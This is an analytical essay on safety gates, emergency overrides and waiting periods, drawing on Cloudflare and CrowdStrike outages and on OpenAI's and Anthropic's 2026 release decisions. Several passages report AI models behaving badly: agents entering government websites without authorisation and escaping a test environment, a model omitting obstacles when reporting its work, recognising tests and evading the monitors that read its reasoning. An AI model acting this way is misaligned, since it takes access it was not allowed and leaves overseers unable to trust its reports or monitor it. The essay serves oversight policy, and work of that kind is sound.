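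If a company applies a strict gate to public releases and a loose one to internal use, a model that fails the strict gate may stay in internal use for longer. The company's engineers then use a system it considers too dangerous for customers, and that system may have access to the company's code and servers. OpenAI seems to recognise this risk, since its new embedded assessors will begin with models in training and internal use, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

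### The release that OpenAI held back

AI developers sometimes postpone a launch over safety concerns. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI also mentioned weaknesses in how the model told users what it had done.

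Altman was due to open the company's annual conference for software developers the next day, which gave the company a good commercial reason to ignore its researchers. The decision is therefore decent evidence that a safety gate can stop a major release at a company under heavy competition.

Other circumstances made it easier for OpenAI to stop. The week before, it had disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and it had paused training of its most advanced models. Another incident after a rushed release would have been very damaging. GPT-6 Astra was also already on sale, so customers had a strong model to use while they waited, much as in the fallback plan for GPT-4o. It is hard to know what OpenAI would have done with no recent incident, no current model to sell and a competitor about to launch.

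OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks later and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had by then cut off its models' internet access and resumed training.

It isn't clear how far the new model fixed the faults that stopped the old one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is close to one of the weaknesses OpenAI had named in September. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

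These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1, the version OpenAI held back, may have been much worse, in which case GPT-6.2 is a real improvement on it. OpenAI also says that it applied its strongest safeguards so far. A sceptic could argue that the company changed its release standard to fit the new model. OpenAI could rule this out by publishing the scores that GPT-6.1 failed to reach and both models' results on the same tests.

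Some press reports overstated how broad the two companies' caution was. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) ("New AIs are already too powerful to be launched") points out that neither company had announced a general halt to releases, and that on 23 November OpenAI began offering a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation.

### Anthropic's change of policy

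A company can also loosen a gate openly, by rewriting its rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if those safeguards were not ready. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

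Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This argument has some force. A pause by one company holds back only that company's models, and the company may also lose the money and influence it needs for safety research. An honest rule may be better than a strict one that executives would break under pressure, since employees and outsiders can at least see what the company has promised.

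The condition weakens the rule. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, the rule would hardly ever require a pause, and it would be weakest when competition is closest and the temptation to rush is greatest. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause about competitors, so each company can use the other as its justification. Both clauses concern competition rather than slow tests or false alarms, so even a fast gate with no false alarms would face the same pressure.

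Nine months later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down anyway. It had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It also wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) better against theft. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

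This gate is better placed than most because it comes before the model exists, so there is no launch event to cancel and no model for staff to use internally while they wait. But Anthropic set the new standard itself, announced it after the delay had begun, and can lower it again.

News outlets disagree about how much else Anthropic has stopped. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models, but also that it has continued to release new models in recent months. The Associated Press story carried by WPXI mentions only the delay in pretraining, which is the safer reading.

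Amodei called the delays costly. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors did not mind, though share prices move for many reasons and the company had gone public less than two weeks earlier. Amodei also asked for laws that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety had kept pace. Such a law would address much of Anthropic's argument for loosening its own rule in February, because its American competitors would have to wait too. It would not bind developers in China, which Amodei estimates is at most 6 to 12 months behind.

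## Emergency overrides: how exceptions become routine and how to limit them

Skipping the gate is sometimes the safer choice when a release fixes a fault that is already harming users. Suppose a fault exposes 100 customer records an hour, the gate takes four hours, the fix has a 5% chance of being bad, and the gate catches 90% of bad fixes. Waiting for the gate exposes 400 more records, while skipping it adds a 4.5% chance of releasing a bad fix. Skipping is therefore safer unless a bad fix would expose more than about 8,900 records (400 / 0.045). A one-line fix is unlikely to do that much damage, but a rewritten login system could.

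If the rules provide no override, an engineer with an urgent fix will probably copy it to the servers by hand and leave no record. An override gives her a permitted route and makes somebody responsible for the decision. But that route is also convenient when there is no emergency.

### How the fast route becomes the usual one

The first override is usually for a real emergency, and it works. A month later, an important customer is annoyed about a minor bug, and somebody asks for another override because they remember how quickly the last fix went out. The next request is for a launch. Each request looks reasonable compared with the previous exception, so the team eventually accepts one that would have looked absurd under the original rule. New colleagues learn that skipping the gate is how the team releases software. Most release candidates are sound anyway, so a run of successful overrides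 is weak evidence that skipping the gate is safe.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of NASA's Space Shuttle programme. On several early flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage, but the shuttles returned safely, and engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. On a very cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed on Challenger and its seven astronauts died.

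Vaughan found that NASA's staff mostly followed their procedures, though people often use her phrase to mean plain rule-breaking. The staff recorded the damage, discussed it and formally accepted it before later flights, so an inspector would have found very few broken rules.

### Two outages on permitted fast routes

Cloudflare carries web traffic for its customers' sites and filters out attacks. It releases software first to a location that only employees use, then to one that serves some non-paying customers, then to three canary locations and finally to everyone, which takes hours or days. In 2019, its firewall rules skipped these stages so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. Once a rule passed the automated tests, Cloudflare sent it to the whole network within seconds. That May, this speed helped it protect customers against a serious flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint.

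On 2 July 2019, a Cloudflare engineer used the emergency route for a minor, non-urgent change. The change was a new rule meant to run in a trial mode that blocks nothing, but it contained a search pattern that used up the processing capacity of every machine handling web traffic. Graham-Cumming (2019) reports in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* that the company lost about 80% of its traffic and that the outage lasted 27 minutes.

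The engineer had followed the procedure. A reviewer had approved the change, the tests had passed, though none measured processor use, and the ticket included a rollback plan. Graham-Cumming lists eleven weaknesses that combined to cause or prolong the outage, including a procedure that let a non-emergency change go worldwide without a staged rollout.

Cloudflare had handled 476 changes to these rules in the previous 60 days, or about one every three hours. Graham-Cumming doesn't say how many were urgent, but emergencies are unlikely to have been that frequent, so the fast route probably carried mostly routine changes. A staged rollout would have had a good chance of containing the fault. The first automated alert came three minutes after the release, so even ten minutes at the employees-only location might have been enough to catch it.

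Cloudflare had designed the fast route for all firewall rules, so the exception was too broad from the start, and the account doesn't describe a stricter practice that slowly eroded. Afterwards, the company decided to stage its firewall rules like other software and reserve the fast route for active attacks.

CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on its customers' computers, made a similar distinction between code and content. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new code went through automated and manual testing and then a staged rollout, starting with the company's own staff. Content files, which tell the software what suspicious behaviour to look for, went through an automated validator before publication but had no staged rollout. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* also reports that content updates had not gone through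 the same internal tests and reviews as software updates.

On 19 July 2024, a bug in CrowdStrike's validator let a faulty content file through, and Windows computers that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Customers could choose to run an older version of the software, but this didn't protect them because the content files arrived separately.

CrowdStrike says it trusted the file because of a stress test in March, confidence in the validator, and the success of four earlier files of the same type. Even if half of all such releases failed, four in a row would succeed 6% of the time, so this record could not show that the fifth would be safe.

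CrowdStrike promised to release content in stages, starting with a canary, and to give customers more control over when they receive it. By 6 August it had added deployment layers and acceptance checks, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

Both companies wrote these accounts themselves, for customers they had just let down. But the companies admit to faults in their own procedures, which makes the accounts fairly credible on this point.

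### Drug cabinets in hospitals

Many hospital wards keep medicines in a computerised cabinet that records who opens it. Typically, a nurse can take out a medicine once a pharmacist has checked the prescription, but an override lets her take it sooner in an emergency.

Jung, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, reviewed 54 publications on these cabinets. One, a 2023 American article, warns that nurses often use the override when there is no emergency and that this contributes to medication errors. Another warns that staff can come to rely too much on the technology.

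This is only weak evidence that people use an emergency route outside emergencies, because the 2023 article is a call for vigilance and Jung and colleagues' summary of it gives no override rate. The summary also doesn't explain why nurses do it. If a patient is in pain and the pharmacist won't reach the prescription for two hours, the override isn't strictly for an emergency, but the slow check is at least part of the reason for it. A hospital could use the cabinet's records to compare overrides with waiting times.

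### Designing an override

The steps below combine common advice from practitioners with lessons from the two outages. Nobody seems to have tested them as a set. Suppose it is 9 p.m. on a Friday, customers can see one another's messages, and the full gate takes five hours.

1. The engineer asks to skip particular checks and writes down why, for example: "Customers have been able to read each other's messages since 20:10, and the permission tests take five hours." One sentence is enough, but "urgent" is not a reason.
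2. A named person outside the team that wants the release decides. This could be a duty manager from another department, with a deputy in case she doesn't answer. The release system should require her recorded approval, so that nobody has to rely on somebody's word, as people did with OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board.
3. The permission covers one release candidate and only the checks named in the request. Fast checks still run, and so does a short canary. In the Cloudflare case, a few minutes with a small group of users would have been worth more than hours of tests that didn't measure processor use.
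4. The permission expires after, say, two hours. Otherwise somebody may use Friday's permission for Monday's release.
5. The skipped checks start immediately on the version that went out. If one of them finds a fault at two in the morning, the team can still roll back before most customers wake up.
6. Within a week, someone who neither requested nor approved the override compares the stated reason with what happened and decides whether the gate or the procedure needs to change.

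Most of the work in this procedure comes after the release. The request takes a few minutes, so it hardly delays an emergency fix. The later tests and review take hours, which makes the override less attractive to someone who only wants to save time. A long form before the release would deter people with real emergencies too.

Overrides that could cause irreversible harm should require a more senior approver and meet a stricter standard, since rolling back a release won't restore deleted records. The team should also consider switching off the faulty feature, which is often quicker and safer than rushing out a repair.

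People get little practice with an override they rarely use. During the 2019 outage, Cloudflare's engineers couldn't log in to their control panel because the login system ran on the network that was down. Some had also lost their access because they hadn't used the panel often enough. To reach other internal systems, they needed a bypass that few of them knew well. A team can avoid this by practising the override a few times a year with a harmless release candidate, and by making sure it doesn't depend on the systems it is meant to restore.

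### Reading the override rate

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of release candidates. Suppose a team that releases 200 candidates a month goes from 4 overrides to 16, so that its rate rises from 2% to 8%. The gate may have become worse, the staff may have become less disciplined, or the team may have had a month of real emergencies. The recorded reasons help to tell these apart:

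| Reason given most often | What to check | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure is false | Whether the skipped checks passed afterwards | A flaky or badly designed check | Repair or quarantine it |
| The gate is too slow | Whether the p95 wait has risen | A slow gate if it has, deadline pressure if it hasn't | Shorten the wait, or plan launches around it |
| Users are being harmed now | Whether an incident report existed before the request | A real emergency | Look for the cause of the incidents and leave the override alone |
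| No reason, or "urgent" | Who approved it | Poor discipline | Reject such requests |

People soon learn which reasons get approved. If nobody questions "users are being harmed", people will start giving that reason for launch-day fixes. The reviewer therefore needs evidence that the requester didn't write, such as the time of the first customer complaint or the time the fix was finished. If the fix was ready four days before the request, it probably wasn't urgent.

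Monthly override counts also vary by chance. A team with 50 release candidates a month and a long-run override rate of 2% will average one override a month, but about 8% of months will have three or more even if nothing has changed.

A low override rate can also be misleading. None of Cloudflare's 476 rule changes would have counted as an override, because the procedure exempted them all. A useful second measure is the share of all changes reaching users that passed the full gate. For example, a company that overrides the gate for three of its 300 software releases and exempts 476 rule changes has an override rate of 1%, but only 38% of its changes pass the full gate.

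### When the gate itself is down

If the gate breaks down for an afternoon, every release candidate gets an inconclusive result. An organisation can block all releases until the gate works again (block by default), or allow them and test later (release by default). It should choose in advance, because during a breakdown the people who most want to release will argue for allowing it.

Releasing by default when a gate returns no result makes breaking the gate the easiest way to bypass it. This can happen by accident, because a faulty release candidate can crash the test machine.

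But blocking by default can leave users exposed to a fault that is already live. The choice depends on what a missed fault could do and what the delay could do:

| Harm from a missed fault | Harm from waiting | What to do while the gate is down |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a misaligned button | A late feature | Release, and run the check later |
| Serious but reversible, such as wrong prices | A late feature | Block, and allow overrides to a small canary if the breakdown lasts |
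| Irreversible, such as deleted records | A late feature | Block for as long as it takes |
| Irreversible | Irreversible harm that is already happening | Block by default, switch the faulty feature off if possible, and otherwise use an override for the smallest fix that will work |

Cloudflare had to make a similar choice with its firewall. It switched the firewall off worldwide at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal within two minutes. It restored the firewall at 14:52, so its customers' sites went 45 minutes without that protection, although Cloudflare's other defences kept working. Most online shops would probably accept that gap, but the operator of a site with medical records might rather have stayed offline.

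### Outside assessors at OpenAI

An organisation that approves its own overrides can also loosen the rules for them. Outsiders can make this harder if they can see what happens inside the organisation.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff will work as embedded assessors. As ITPro describes their tasks, Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse them during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

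The critics' main complaint is that Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio reports that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's staff, they have to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve or reject members of the assessors' teams. It can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

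OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some of the limits are sensible, since a careless outsider with full access could leak a model's weights.

The approved list is harder to defend if the aim is to find bypasses. The engineer asked to skip a review is the person most likely to know it was skipped, and she has little reason to come forward if her employer takes part in the conversation. None of the four tasks, as ITPro describes them, includes checking whether releases went through the required reviews. The assessors may well find dangerous behaviour in a model without learning that a manager overrode a test. Giving one assessor the override records and permission to talk privately to anyone named in them would help.

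Limited time also constrains investigations. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

### Legal duties

Laws can turn a company's own safety rules into legal obligations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act is due to impose similar duties in 2027. An engineer whose manager wants to skip a test required by the framework then has a much better argument for refusing, because skipping it may put the company in breach of the law.

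But the developer writes the framework, and if it includes a broad exception, using that exception breaks no law, just as Cloudflare's engineer broke no rule. A strict framework also exposes the developer to more liability, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer a vague one. The duty is most useful when the framework specifies who may grant an override, for what reasons and for how long.

California is also suing OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition, as reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, not for failure to follow a published framework. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that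 it tested under strict controls while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment.

OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the state wins, companies will have a reason to keep their public assurances, though they could also promise less. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, so it can only deter bypasses.

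### Minimum waiting periods

A minimum waiting period delays a release even if it has passed every test. For example, Cloudflare's *Deploy content security rules in production*, a guide for customers who control what code may load on their web pages, recommends spending at least seven days logging what a new rule would block before enforcing it. A shorter trial could miss a page that staff open only on Mondays, and faster machines wouldn't prevent that.

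For AI models, annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a legal minimum before a developer's own staff may use a new model. It would work roughly as follows:

- The developer sends an outside auditor a hash of each checkpoint, which is a short fingerprint of its exact weights.
- For a fixed number of days after that, staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 calendar days and might rise to 90.
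- Training may continue in the meantime. If the wait also blocked training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.
- The rule covers a family of models once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model that completed its wait.
- In an emergency, the auditor may release one named checkpoint early, only to respond to a specific incident. A public body later confirms or revokes the decision.

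The emergency exception has most of the features of a sound override: an approver outside the company, a stated reason, a narrow scope and a later review.

The proposal starts the wait before internal use because a model can do harm before the public has it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes this case and adds that even storing a powerful model's weights could be an unacceptable risk if someone might steal them. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against delaying public release unless development and internal use are delayed too.

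The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a narrower rule, under which it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, objects that nobody outside the company is monitoring this and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. An auditor with the hashes could confirm when the wait began, but would also need access to internal records to find out what staff used the model for.

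The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants the clock to start only when a company releases the model to the public, according to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026). Patel argues that a company that doesn't trust its safeguards against public misuse should certainly not let the model help build the next one. The argument is good, but his rule would also give a company in a hurry a reason to rush the public release.

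The proposed periods vary a lot, and some are shorter than existing guidance on testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects several of the figures:

| Period | Length | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| annawang's starting value | 10 calendar days (6 to 8 working days) | Internal use beyond safety testing |
| Anthropic's rule | 14 calendar days (10 working days) | Use of the model to improve future models |
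| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | At least 20 working days, for most systemic risks | Nothing; this is the time it considers appropriate for an evaluation |
| METR's access to GPT-5 in 2025 | Four weeks | Nothing; this is how long METR had before the release |
| Amodei's recommendation | 60 to 90 calendar days | Use of the model to improve future models |

According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR spent three of its four weeks with GPT-5 on active evaluation. A ten-day wait would have been too short for that work.

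A fixed wait before release gives teams less reason to skip tests, even though the usual advice is to make gates fast so that people are less likely to bypass them. At an ordinary gate, a team that drops a slow test can release sooner. If the model has to wait 20 days anyway, dropping a five-day test gains nothing. A fixed wait also protects the tests when a model arrives late, as GPT-4o did, because the launch has to be postponed instead.

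The temptation to evade the whole rule remains, and it grows with the length of the wait, which is a good reason to have an outside auditor time the wait. A ten-day wait would be unworkable for a team that releases code several times a day, but a developer that releases a few major models a year can plan for it. Fast tests are still useful during the wait because they leave more days for repeated runs and expert work.

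Waiting periods may delay AI progress less than one might think. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added them to a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because research continued with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. They present this as a criticism, since Amodei hopes that slowing down will gain a year or two, but for someone who mainly wants time to test, the short delay is a reason to wait. The numbers come from a single forecasting model, so they are very uncertain. OpenAI says that its own safety reviews slow its releases but give it more confidence.

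Repairs are the hardest case for a minimum wait. If a developer finds a dangerous fault and retrains the model to remove it, the repaired model has new weights and a new hash, so the waiting period starts again. Staff might have to use the faulty version, or no model, for another 10 to 90 days. The auditor's exception is meant for such cases, but a developer that patches its models every week could soon be requesting an exception every week. A shorter wait for small changes to a model that has already completed the full period would reduce the number of requests. Someone would have to judge which changes are small, preferably someone outside the team that wants the release.
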